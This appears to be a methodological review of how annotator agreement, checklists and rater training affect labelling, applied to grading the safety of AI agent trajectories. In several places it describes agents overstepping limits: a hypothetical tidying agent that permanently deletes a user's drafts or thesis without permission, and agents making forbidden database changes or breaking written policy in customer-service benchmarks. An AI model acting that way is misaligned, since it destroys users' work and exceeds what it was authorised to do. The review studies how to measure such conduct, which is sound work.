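A worked example can show annotators where a boundary lies when a rule would be hard to write. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis studied 20 experienced English teachers who scored recorded answers from the speaking part of the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. In the first of four sessions, the teachers had no rubric or training, only a set of example answers with their scores. Their severity and internal consistency were already typical of language tests in regular use.

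Davis suggests that the examples may have been enough for experienced teachers to apply the scale. This cannot be confirmed from the study, because every teacher saw the examples, and people who have assessed students for years might have been consistent without them. Internal consistency also means only that each rater applied a steady standard, not that all raters applied the same one. After training that included the rubric, examples with explanations, and practice with feedback, the teachers agreed more with each other and with the reference scores, so the examples alone had left room for improvement.

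The more accurate and consistent teachers reviewed the examples more often and took longer to decide. This fits the idea that examples help, although careful people might simply check examples more and take more time. Davis also found a small correlation between each score and that teacher's previous score, which suggests that raters judge partly by comparison with the last response they heard. If people grading agent runs do this too, the severity grade for the tidying run could depend on whether the previous agent had wiped a server or misspelled a filename. Keeping examples in view would give annotators a more stable comparison.

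Chiang and Lee tested examples more directly, with less encouraging results. They added four sample annotations to one of their vague instructions, using one set that highlighted only the most essential words and another that highlighted whole phrases. The samples influenced what workers marked. Those who saw whole phrases highlighted marked 45% of the words in film reviews, compared with 32% for those given the same instruction without samples. But workers who saw the same samples still agreed with each other much less than workers given the precise rule.

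These samples showed the right answer without giving a reason, so workers had to guess the principle behind it. A safety example labeled only "unsafe" has the same problem. Someone who sees that label on the tidying run might conclude that agents should never delete files, should never bypass the recycle bin, or should first check whether files are identical. These rules lead to different labels on the next trajectory. Adding an explanation to the example should help, but neither Chiang and Lee nor Davis compared the same examples with and without explanations.

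Past decisions can also replace written rules. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared the usual practice of consulting written guidelines with the use of precedents, which participants selected from similar past cases found by software. The participants were 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated how toxic posts were. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's reference labels more often, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points.

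The improvement was statistically significant when the chosen precedents determined the outcome, but not in any group when participants looked at the same precedents and made the final decision themselves. Being bound by relevant cases therefore seems to have helped more than seeing them. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy, not agreement between participants, but people who match the same reference more often will usually match each other more often. Their method treats past decisions as correct. Applying it to agent safety would make labels more consistent, but if earlier annotators had ignored lost drafts, later ones would have to do the same.

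*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model annotator's labels with and without examples in its prompt. OpenAI's o1 model labelled failures in records of several agents working together, using a list of 14 failure types that human experts had refined over repeated labelling rounds. The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.58 without examples and 0.77 with examples from the human-labelled records. The share of human-labelled failures that the model found rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of its labels that were correct rose from 68% to 83%, so it was not just flagging more or fewer failures.

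This is a substantial gain in agreement, but only with one group of experts. The examples came from the same labelling effort as the reference labels, so the model may have learned that group's habits as well as the meaning of the categories. The categories also describe why a team of agents failed at its task, such as repeating steps or withholding information, and most such failures harm nobody. The result is weak evidence about human annotators, because a model receives the examples with every record, while a person may read them once and be working from memory days later.

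### Checklists

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how a checklist affects human agreement. Three specialists in language processing judged how well five language models had followed 50 instructions. They first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered yes-or-no questions specific to each instruction. For a request to write ten hotel reviews, for example, they said whether there were exactly ten and whether each was one sentence long.

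Qin and colleagues compared the two methods by converting both sets of results into verdicts on which of two models did better, or whether they tied. Fleiss' kappa for these verdicts was 0.28 with overall scores and 0.53 with the checklist. The increase was larger for simple instructions (0.24 to 0.54) than for complex ones (0.30 to 0.49).

The order of the two methods may have contributed to the gain. The specialists always gave their overall scores before using the checklist, so that its questions would not influence those scores. This meant they had already read and thought about every response when they started the checklist. Having some specialists use the checklist first would have shown how much the order mattered.

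The *InFoBench* questions were also unusually easy to agree on. An expert wrote each set, a second expert checked it, and the two revised it until both found the questions clear. Many were about things that anyone can count. A safety checklist can include similarly factual questions, such as whether the agent deleted a file, but it also needs questions about whether the user would have consented. Annotators could disagree about consent as much as they disagreed about the original safety label. The *InFoBench* gain is therefore more likely to carry over to questions about what an agent did than to questions about whether it should have done it.

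Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, found a similar improvement with long texts, which resemble trajectories more closely. Annotators checked 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles against the originals. They either gave each summary a single accuracy rating or judged each clause as supported or unsupported, with the share of supported clauses as the score. With clause-by-clause judgements, the average standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. In a third set, where the researchers had stopped the summarising models from copying long phrases, it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

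The result for stories is the least certain, because Krishna and colleagues took the overall ratings from an earlier project with different annotators. More generally, averaging many small judgments reduces the spread of scores even if annotators disagree about the individual judgments. Two annotators who each reject two clauses out of 20 will both give a score of 90, even if they rejected entirely different clauses. A smaller spread is useful for comparing the average quality of two systems, but it is weaker evidence that annotators found the same errors.

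Safety labels cannot rely on this averaging. An agent that takes 39 harmless steps and then deletes a user's thesis would score 97.5% if every step counted equally. Most safety checklists would need a rule such as "one serious violation makes the run unsafe", and under that rule small disagreements accumulate. Suppose two annotators answer ten questions about a harmless run, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation on any question. They will disagree on about 4% of individual questions, but each will label about 18% of harmless runs unsafe, and their safety labels will differ on about 30% of those runs. Longer checklists increase disagreement on the final label, so a team should measure agreement on that label as well as on the questions.

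Researchers have also given checklists to model annotators. In TICK, a language model writes a checklist for each task. Cook and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that these checklists improved the match between automated and human evaluations. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, 2025) tested eight models with six ways of generating checklists, one of which used TICK's prompt without its examples. They applied a checklist only where a model's repeated judgments of the same response had been inconsistent.

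Using checklists selectively brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models chose the better of two responses, but in none when they scored single responses. No way of writing checklists was best for all models. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many questions that did not improve the match with human scores closely resembled criteria that people had written themselves. They take this as a sign that the human scores may have been inconsistent. If so, the experiment underestimates the benefit of checklists, but it still gives no reason to expect model annotators to improve as dependably as the people Qin and colleagues studied.

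### When annotators do not read the instructions

Detailed guidelines can raise agreement only among people who read them. In Röttger's experiment, annotators had to open a link to see the guidelines, and the kappa of 0.78 suggests that most did. If 30% had not opened it, and had agreed with everyone else about as often as people giving personal opinions agreed with each other, raw agreement would have been about 84% instead of 94%, and kappa about 0.45. A team that saw this kappa might rewrite a good rubric when the problem was that some annotators hadn't read it.

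Some annotators skip even short instructions. Chiang and Lee told workers that they had to mark at least one word and that submissions with none would be rejected. When the platform required only that workers had had more than 80% of their past work approved, about 17% of the submissions for the common-sense questions marked nothing. With a threshold of 95%, about 1.7% did. Some workers at every threshold submitted plainly careless work, such as marking only the first word of each text. Chiang and Lee eventually selected workers by hand, using trial tasks, before comparing instructions, so their results show how instructions affect conscientious annotators.

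Conscientious annotators may also stop consulting a rubric once they think they know it. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two annotators use 12 written guidelines to label 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Both reported that they relied more and more on their own criteria and checked the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences, a habit also found among security specialists who score software vulnerabilities. This need not cause errors if the annotators have absorbed the rules, but their labels do not show whether they have.

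Ruggeri and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having another pair of annotators name the guidelines that applied to each sentence, without telling them which label each guideline led to. The researchers then derived the labels from the guidelines named. Agreement on these labels was no higher, with alphas of 0.46 and 0.58 in two batches of 100 sentences, compared with 0.54 and 0.62 for the pair who labelled in the usual way. Only two people used each method, so differences of this size may come from the individuals. The difference in time was clearer, as naming guidelines took about 150 minutes per batch and the usual method took 60.

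Naming the guidelines did reveal disagreements that the labels would have hidden. The two annotators chose different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences, but in 66 of those cases their choices still led to the same label. Annotators of the tidying run might agree that it was unsafe, one because the deletion was irreversible and the other because the agent had not checked whether the files were identical. They would then disagree about an agent that moved unchecked files to the recycle bin. Asking for the relevant rule on every trajectory would be expensive, but asking on a sample would show a team which rules annotators confuse before the confusion affects the labels.

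## Controlled trials of rater training

A team that knows which rules its annotators read differently can train them before the real labelling starts. Psychologists have long studied such training for people who rate employees, and other researchers have tried it with people who mark clinical examinations and student work. In the most informative trials, researchers randomly assign raters to training or no training, then have both groups score the same cases. None of the trials described here involved content moderators or people labelling AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence of how much training would help annotators label trajectories.

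### Frame-of-reference training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, divided rater training into four types. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020) describe these in more detail in *Rater Training in Medical Education*. Rater error training warns raters about habits such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects every score. Behavioural observation training teaches them to record what they see before they judge it. Performance dimension training explains each quality on the rating form. Frame-of-reference training also gives raters a shared standard for what each score means, so it is the closest of the four to a calibration round.

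A training session for severity grades might begin with the trainer defining each dimension, such as whether the user had authorised the action and whether anyone could undo it. The annotators then see examples at each level. For recoverability, these might be a file moved to the recycle bin, a file deleted while an old backup exists, and a file destroyed for good. Next, each annotator grades a practice trajectory alone, and the group compares its grades on a whiteboard. Finally, the trainer reveals and explains the reference grade for each dimension. In experiments where students rated managers on video, a session of this kind took about 45 minutes.

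The reference scores usually come from experts who rate the practice cases independently and then agree on a final score. A calibration round may have no such outside standard, in which case annotators can only bring their scores closer to each other's.

### Accuracy and agreement

Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis combined 29 comparative studies. According to Vergis and colleagues, it found that all four types of training had moderate benefits and that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy the most. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

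Accuracy here means closeness to expert scores, not agreement between raters. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, argues that comparing raters with experts gives direct evidence of good rating, while comparing them with each other gives only indirect evidence. Either accuracy or agreement can improve without the other. Suppose experts give a case 2 points and four raters give it 3, 4, 4 and 5. If training lowers every rater's score by two points, their average error falls from 2 points to 0.5, but they disagree with each other as much as before.

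The gain in accuracy also depends on how researchers measure it. Roch and colleagues found one of the two largest improvements in behavioural accuracy, which is whether raters correctly register what the person did. With agent trajectories, the equivalent would be noticing that a delete command bypassed the recycle bin.

The other was Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores for several people on one dimension with the experts' scores for the same people. A correlation ignores constant differences, so a rater who always scores one point above the experts and a rater who always scores one point below them both get a perfect result. These two raters never give the same score, and with a pass mark of 4 they would disagree about every case the experts scored 3 or 4. A large gain on this measure is therefore weak evidence that safety labels would match more often.

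Experiments with 471 students at three American universities come closer to measuring agreement. Each student received either frame-of-reference training or a general film about assessing performance, then rated one weak and one strong manager on video. The difference between the managers accounted for 55% of the variation in the trained students' scores, compared with 34% for students who saw the film. Differences between raters accounted for a smaller share in the trained group. But the trained students' scores for the same manager were only slightly less spread out. The change seems to have come mostly from trained students scoring the two managers further apart, mainly by giving the weak one lower scores.

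That is still useful for severity grading, where annotators need to recognise bad conduct. However, the experiments used only two videos, and the untrained students had no practice case.

### Which part of the training works

Trials of rater training need a practice-only comparison because practice alone may improve ratings. McCusker and Hauenstein, in *Rater training*, criticise earlier studies for using control groups so undemanding that training could easily look effective. They separated the components of frame-of-reference training and compared them with a more rigorous control group. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on their practice ratings increased the gain. The training content improved agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than the control group.

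A team that judged this training by kappa alone would have overestimated how much explaining the standard helped. A team with only an hour for training would probably do better to spend most of it on practice trajectories with feedback than on explaining the rubric at greater length. But the benefit depends on the quality of the reference labels, because feedback based on a poor label would teach annotators the same mistake.

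*The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), another meta-analysis, found that training helped people judge others more accurately and that the training approach mattered more than its length.

### Weak and null results in medical education

Trials with doctors have been less encouraging. Vergis and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of training for physicians who assess trainees, and ten found no effect. Of the other four, only one found better agreement between raters. Another found more accurate scores, and two found improvements in written evaluations.

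Many of these studies were too small to detect a realistic benefit. Only two of the 14 calculated how many participants they needed, and one of those recruited too few. In one trial, 47 surgeons scored videos of trainees stitching and tying knots, and about half of the surgeons watched a seven-minute training film first. The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people rated. On a simple scale of overall competence, it was 0.71 for the trained surgeons and 0.46 for the others. A real gain of that size would be valuable, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, so the difference may have been due to chance.

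*Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites another null result, from a workshop for doctors who score residents' meetings with patients. The workshop combined all four types of training. Of the 52 doctors who took part, 31 were randomized either to attend immediately or to wait until after a follow-up test four weeks later. On videotaped meetings, reliability rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who had attended and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

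The results for all 52 doctors would have looked much better on their own. The reliability of their scores for real residents rose from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after, and the doctors also became more confident. But the typical error in a score was similar in both years. Reliability may have risen because the residents differed more from each other, much as kappa can rise when unsafe cases become more common.

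Yeates and colleagues then ran a larger trial, in which 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools scored videos of students discussing asthma treatment with a patient, on a scale from 6 to 27. Those in the training group first scored two practice videos of the same task, saw an expert panel's score and reasons after each, and discussed them for ten minutes. Both groups scored the same two test videos, one of a good performance and one that the panel considered a narrow fail. Training did not bring the examiners' scores closer together. The median distance from the average score was 3.0 points with training and 2.5 without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

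Training did change verdicts on the weaker student, whom 37% of trained examiners failed, compared with 21% of untrained ones. Yeates and colleagues count this as a benefit because it matches the panel's verdict. But the published percentages imply that two randomly chosen examiners would agree on this student 66% of the time without training and only 53% of the time with it. Agreement was lower with training because most untrained examiners passed the student, while trained examiners were more evenly divided. Good training could likewise lower agreement before raising it if nearly all annotators overlook a harm in a trajectory.

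The panel's verdict may not have been the right standard. Its members' scores for the weaker student ranged from 10 to 21, and the examiners' average was about three points higher than the panel's.

Yeates and colleagues also report that training helped examiners whose first score was far from the average. Among these 60 outliers, the median distance from the average score for the weaker student was 3.0 points with training and 4.7 without. This result is doubtful because of how the researchers selected the outliers. A trained examiner's first video was a practice video, but an untrained examiner's first video was one of the two test videos. The untrained outliers were therefore partly people with extreme scores on the test itself. The trained outliers had been extreme on a different video, so they would tend to score closer to the average on the test even if the training did nothing.

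### Training in a group or alone

Calibration rounds rely on discussion because annotators are assumed to learn from hearing each other's reasons. Raczynski tested this with 66 people who marked essays for a statewide writing assessment. Some trained together under an expert, and the others worked through the material at their own pace with individual help from a trainer. Both groups then scored 50 essays. The self-paced training was cheaper and as effective as the group training at making scores match the experts'. Everyone received training, so the trial cannot show how much either format improved scoring compared with no training. Raczynski measured accuracy rather than agreement between raters, so group discussion could still have affected agreement.

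In *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics*, Stafford, Cousins and colleagues measured agreement in a pilot with 12 university teachers who scored online portfolios of student work. Six teachers spent three hours discussing the rubric and three practice portfolios as a group, while the other six covered the same material one-to-one with the trainer. On ten portfolios that everyone scored, teachers trained as a group gave identical scores 24% of the time (kappa 0.05), and those trained individually did so 30% of the time (kappa 0.12).

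The pilot's abstract reports that group training increased confidence, but no change in confidence was statistically significant. The comparison of agreement is also uncertain because five of the six teachers trained individually came from the English department and may have shared a standard before they began, while the group was more mixed. The pilot is too small to show that discussion does harm, but it does not support the common belief that discussion produces agreement.

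When Stafford and colleagues merged the five possible scores into three, agreement rose to 67% in the group condition and 73% in the individual condition. For the individually trained raters, this meant treating every score from 1 to 3 as the same, and Stafford and colleagues call the resulting scores meaningless. A safety team could also raise agreement by merging severity grades, but its labels would no longer distinguish a misplaced file from a destroyed one.

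Studies with no comparison group have reached opposite conclusions. *The Effects of Rater Training on Inter-Rater Agreement* (Pufpaff, Clarke and Jones, 2015) found little or no improvement when university staff scored the work of student teachers before and after training. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after raters were trained. Neither study had untrained raters score the same material at the same times, so neither result can be attributed to the training with confidence. Pufpaff and colleagues also used new student work for the second round, which may have been harder to score. Calibration rounds for safety datasets often lack a control group too.

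### How long the effects last

Annotators may drift back to their old standards during a large labelling project, which can take weeks. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies from the health professions and found no consistent link between the time since training and the training's effect. In one study, doctors who had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier were stricter than untrained doctors but no more accurate. In another, training of up to two and a half hours had not improved agreement when examiners scored the same videos again two months later.

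The review's best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a study of 36 physical therapists. Two 90-minute online discussions made therapists more accurate than a control group that only had the rubric explained, both immediately and a month later. Therapists who were already accurate did not improve. The reviewed studies used different tasks and training, so their results cannot be combined to estimate how quickly the effect of training fades.

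Vergis and colleagues describe a trial of a four-day course for doctors that followed them for eight months, the longest follow-up in their account. They report that agreement improved and stayed higher. Yeates and colleagues say the same trial made doctors stricter but had little effect on the range of their scores. If Yeates and colleagues are right, the trial is better evidence for a lasting change in severity than for lasting agreement.

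Yeates and colleagues also cite a programme in which six hours of training over three months moderately reduced differences between assessors. They suggest that the total amount of training may matter more than how soon before scoring it takes place, or that spreading examples over time helps people remember them. Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of training and its benefit, so adding hours is not a dependable solution. For safety labelling, a team could include a few trajectories with established reference labels in every batch, and retrain annotators when their answers drift from those labels.

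### Whether raters should converge

Some researchers in medical education question whether uniform scores are the right goal. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, explain that differences between assessors may be errors or legitimate disagreements between experts. Two examiners may score a consultation differently because one noticed the student's careful questions and the other noticed a poor explanation of the treatment. Training both to look for the same things could discard useful observations. Thampy and colleagues similarly note that stricter scoring after training may mean that examiners have moved closer to the right standard or that they have suppressed sound professional judgment.

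Vergis and colleagues acknowledge the related objection that dividing competence into separately scored skills loses the overall impression and works poorly for teamwork. They reply that medical schools still need reliable scores for important decisions, and that technical skills such as stitching suit standard scales well. Yeates and colleagues add that clinical examinations of this kind usually aim to estimate one correct score for each student. Differences between examiners make that score less precise, and a lenient examiner may pass someone who is not ready to treat patients.

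The argument for consistent scoring is convincing when a decision depends on the score. Neither a student's exam result nor an agent's safety label should depend on who assigned it. But a team can require one final label without training annotators to notice the same evidence. Thampy and colleagues distinguish training people to give the same score from helping them develop shared, defensible reasoning. An annotator who flags an unusual harm and explains why gives the team a chance to correct the rubric, even if the others disagree.

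How much training increases agreement probably depends on the question. Thampy and colleagues cite a study in which training made examiners more accurate at scoring a physical examination but not communication, where several approaches may be reasonable. By analogy, training should help more with judging whether an agent deleted a file permanently than with judging whether it should have asked first. For questions like the second, a team that trains annotators to give one answer should also keep the answers and reasons they gave before training.

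## Agreement before and after calibration in safety datasets

Some teams that build safety datasets measure how often their annotators agree, hold a calibration round or revise the rubric, and then measure again. Their results are more relevant to agent safety than those of the randomised trials with examiners and students, because these annotators judge harmful text or records of what AI systems did. But none of the projects described here had a comparison group that kept labelling without the discussion or new rules. Where agreement rose, the cause may have been calibration, practice, easier cases or a change in how agreement was calculated.

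The projects labelled different things. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators graded how likely social media posts from India were to provoke physical violence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, had three AI safety researchers label reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before they answer. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, trained clinical psychology graduate students to score chatbot replies to people seeking mental-health support. Cemri and colleagues labelled failures in records of agent teams, and Im labelled records of agents in customer-service episodes.

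| Project | Measure | Before | After | New cases the second time? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmPot* | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 | 0.53 | Not stated | Categories and guidelines |
| Li and colleagues, practice traces | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.80 | Apparently not | Nothing reported |
| Li and colleagues, main labelling | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.72 and 0.75 | Yes | Cases without a consensus dropped |
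| Cemri and colleagues, three rounds | Cohen's kappa | Not in the main text | 0.88 | Yes | Definitions, after each round |
| Cemri and colleagues, unfamiliar systems | Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.79 | Yes | Systems and tasks |
| Im, policy compliance | Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 | No | Definition of compliance |
| Badawi and colleagues | Match with experts' labels | About 74% | 78.8% | Apparently yes | One reviewer dropped |

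Only *HarmPot* reports a large rise, and that team changed its categories as well as its instructions.

### Relabelling cases that annotators have discussed

Li and colleagues calibrated their experts on 50 reasoning traces. The experts read the annotation manual together, then independently labelled each trace as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Their kappa was 0.71, and they discussed their differences until it reached 0.80. Both figures appear to refer to the same 50 traces. If so, the second mostly reflects how many disagreements the discussion resolved, and is closer to a measure of adjudication than to a test of calibration.

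Suppose two annotators label 50 trajectories, each marks half of them unsafe, and they agree on 35. Their kappa is 0.40. They discuss the other 15 and settle ten, so they now agree on 45 and their kappa is 0.80. They may have learned a rule they can apply to other trajectories, or they may only have agreed on labels for those ten. The team can find out only by having them label new trajectories.

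When the experts in Li's project later labeled new material, kappa was 0.72 on a pilot set of 1,600 answers and reasoning traces, and 0.75 on a test set of 2,200 traces. Both figures are closer to the 0.71 from before the discussion than to the 0.80 from after it. The new material may have been harder than the practice traces, so the discussion may still have improved agreement. But quoting 0.80 as the experts' reliability would overstate it.

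Stopping calibration when agreement reaches a target inflates the final figure, even if every round uses new cases. For example, two annotators might agree on 80% of cases in the long run, a rate that discussion does not change. If they label 20 new cases per round and stop once they agree on at least 18, they have about a 21% chance of reaching that target in any one round and about a 60% chance of reaching it within four. The team would then report agreement of 90% or more, although the annotators' long-run rate was still 80%.

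Cemri and colleagues also continued until agreement was high, but they drew new records for each round. Three expert annotators independently labelled five randomly chosen records, discussed their disagreements, and then reworded, added, merged or removed entries in the list of failure types. Over three rounds, the discussions alone took about ten hours, or 40 minutes per record. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds.

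They then tested the finished list, with no changes to the definitions, on two agent systems and two sets of tasks they had not used to develop it. Kappa was 0.79. Because the cases were new and the definitions fixed, this is the most convincing result in the table. It suggests that most of the agreement carried over to unfamiliar systems. They do not mention any new annotators, though, so the annotators may have been the same people who had spent ten hours settling what the definitions meant.

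The drop from 0.88 to 0.79 may also mean very little, because the samples were small. Cemri and colleagues released 21 records that three experts had labelled for these agreement checks. Fifteen came from the three rounds, which leaves six for the unfamiliar systems. Each annotator made 14 yes-or-no decisions per record, one for each failure type, so a round of five records gave 70 decisions and the six records gave 84. If annotators ticked a failure type about a fifth of the time, a kappa of 0.88 would mean about three disagreements in 70 decisions, and 0.79 would mean about six in 84.

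### Changing the categories or the cases

The *HarmPot* annotators graded posts from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a post could well trigger violence whatever the context. In a first trial with about 500 posts, alpha for this grade was 0.25. The team then clarified the guidelines, merged some overlapping categories (race, ethnicity and nationality became "descent"), and added categories for how a post is phrased. In the second trial, alpha was 0.53.

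Alpha rose for ratings of how dangerous a post is, but most of the changes the team describes concern other labels, such as the merged categories, which record whom a post mentions. Merging them might have helped indirectly, because annotators also grade the individual passages that refer to each group. The clearer guidelines and practice are each at least as likely to explain the rise. If the second trial reused posts from the first, familiarity with them could also have contributed.

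Merging categories automatically raises agreement measured on the merged categories, as it did when Stafford and colleagues merged five scores into three. A team can check for this by merging the first-round labels in the same way and recalculating agreement. Any further rise in the second round needs another explanation. This check does not work for newly added categories, because annotators could not have chosen them in the first round.

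After the second trial, the *HarmPot* team held group discussions about the remaining disagreements and found most of them reasonable. The annotators came from different political, religious and cultural backgrounds, and the team decided to publish each annotator's labels separately rather than push for more agreement.

Changing the cases between rounds can hide an improvement in agreement as well as create one. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) labelled news articles and Reddit posts in four rounds. They chose the first round's texts at random, and 85% contained no stigma. For the second, they used a language model to find likely examples. In the third, they introduced a rule that a text counts only if it displays stigma rather than discussing or criticising it. They then clarified another rule, trained the annotators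 on borderline cases, and chose texts for the fourth round on which three language models had disagreed most.

The cases changed along with the rules, as in the study of Bluesky posts, so a change in agreement between rounds would not show whether the rules had helped. Over all four rounds, exact agreement on whether a text contained stigma was 0.66, with an AC1 of 0.40. The annotators were two psychology professors and two doctoral students who specialise in stigma, and they had a codebook with definitions, rules and examples. So expertise and detailed instructions together did not produce high agreement on texts the team had largely selected for their difficulty.

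Finding hard cases is a good way to improve a rubric, because easy ones reveal few of its gaps. But a team that also wants to measure progress needs a separate random sample in every round.

### Leaving out cases and annotators

Li and colleagues kept only samples on which the experts reached a final consensus, and say they calculated kappa from the final consensus labels. It is unclear what this means, because kappa would have been 1 if the consensus had replaced all three experts' labels. Some experts may have changed their labels after discussing ambiguous cases, or the calculation may have left out cases with no consensus. Either would raise kappa above the level the experts reached independently.

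Leaving out the cases that annotators find hardest can raise measured agreement without making the annotators more reliable. For example, suppose three annotators choose among three equally common labels for 100 trajectories. They all agree on 60, split two to one on 30, and choose three different labels for the other ten. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so average pairwise agreement is 70% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.55. If the team drops the ten trajectories with no majority, agreement rises to 78%. Kappa rises to 0.67 if the three labels are still equally common.

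Baes and colleagues report high agreement on a similarly selected group, the texts in which every annotator had already found stigma. AC1 was 0.82 for the general domain of stigma, such as public stigma or self-stigma, and 0.89 for whether public stigma took the form of a belief, an emotion or a behaviour. They note that the group was small. It also consists of the clearest examples, because it excludes any text in which an annotator saw no stigma. In an agent dataset, agreement on the type of harm would be inflated if the team calculated it only for trajectories that everyone had called unsafe.

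A team can also raise agreement by dropping annotators. Badawi and colleagues began with seven reviewers, who scored chatbot replies on attributes such as how directive they were and whether they shifted the topic. Three clinical experts who had written the scoring scheme provided the reference labels. After a workshop about their first-round disagreements, the reviewers scored a second set. Six matched the experts more often this time, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The team excluded the seventh, who matched the experts less often than before and had the lowest overall score, 69.5%.

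Badawi and colleagues take the six reviewers' improvements as confirmation that the calibration worked. This is partly circular, because they used the second-round results to decide which reviewers to keep. The six improved by 4.6 points on average. Including the seventh reviewer would have reduced the average gain to below 4 points, which is still an improvement, but the claim that every reviewer improved depends on excluding the seventh.

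The sample was also small. Each reviewer gave 400 scores per round, but these came from only five points in conversations, with five chatbot replies at each point scored on many attributes. Slightly easier conversations in the second set could have produced a gain of this size. For six attributes, the team also counted neighbouring scores as a match, which makes the percentages higher than exact agreement would be.

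Removing an unreliable annotator is sensible when the aim is to produce good labels, but it is misleading to then present the remaining annotators' agreement as the effect of training or the rubric. Screening tests before the main labelling create the same problem. If a team trains 20 people and keeps the 10 who pass a test, those 10 will probably agree more than the full 20 would have, even if the training taught them nothing.

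Some people also pass by luck. Suppose every candidate would match the reference labels 75% of the time in the long run, and the pass mark is 16 out of 20. About 41% would pass, with an average score of 84%. On the next set of cases, their average would fall back to about 75%. A team should therefore measure its chosen annotators on new cases and report how many candidates it rejected. A test scored against reference labels can also remove people who see harms that the rubric's writers missed, since their correct answers would count as mistakes.

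### A recalibration meeting fixed in advance

Im's study has the best-documented recalibration of these projects. Im ran agents through 2,160 episodes of airline and retail customer service on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents must follow a written company policy. Im and a product manager at the same company, who had taken no part in designing the study, then labelled 120 of the episodes. They practised on one episode from outside the sample and then froze the guideline. Neither could see which model had produced an episode, what result the automatic evaluators had given it or which answer the benchmark treated as correct.

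The two annotators answered three questions about each episode. They agreed most often on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (raw agreement 0.842, kappa 0.686), less often on whether its decision to change the data or leave them unchanged was right (0.750 and 0.477), and least often on whether it had complied with policy (0.650 and 0.317), although both had the policy to refer to.

The procedure allowed the annotators one meeting to align their criteria, followed by one independent relabelling of policy compliance. At the meeting, they decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule but then corrected its mistake would now count as compliant. After relabelling, raw agreement rose to 0.742 and AC1 to 0.595, but kappa did not rise.

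Im's figures are precise enough to work out the counts behind them. Before the meeting, the annotators agreed on 78 of the 120 episodes, and both found a violation in either 30 or 48 (the figures fit both counts). After the meeting, they agreed on 89, but both found a violation in only 13. In the remaining 31, only one of them did. Among the episodes that at least one annotator flagged, the share that both flagged was at least 42% before the meeting and 30% after it. So the annotators agreed more often overall but less often about which episodes broke the policy.

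The two annotators, who were colleagues, then adjudicated their remaining disagreements by discussion. The final reference labels contain 37 policy violations. Both annotators had independently found only 13 of these, so the other 24, nearly two-thirds, must have come from adjudication. Im is suitably cautious about the policy labels and does not rank the automatic evaluators on them. None of the evaluators in the main comparison did better on policy compliance than a rule that calls every episode compliant.

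The new criterion may also have excluded violations that matter. Im cites a study of the same benchmark's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke policy even though the final state of the database was correct. An annotator who looks only at the final state would probably pass those episodes. The tidying agent would also pass if it had deleted the drafts and then restored them from a backup, but a team that wanted to know whether agents delete files without permission would need to record the deletion.

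The relabelling has two of the weaknesses described above, because the annotators labelled the same episodes again and used a changed definition. If they had also relabelled one of the other two questions, whose definitions had not changed, any rise in agreement there would have shown how much a second look contributes without a new criterion. However, Im fixed the procedure in advance, did not repeat it to reach a target, and published both the original labels and the reasons for each adjudicated label. Without the full set of coefficients, readers could not have detected the fall in agreement about violations.

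Im's main automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 92.3% of the episodes that the benchmark failed. It also passed 10 or 11 of the 11 episodes in which an agent had made a forbidden change to the database, depending on whether the judge received the policy and the full transcript.

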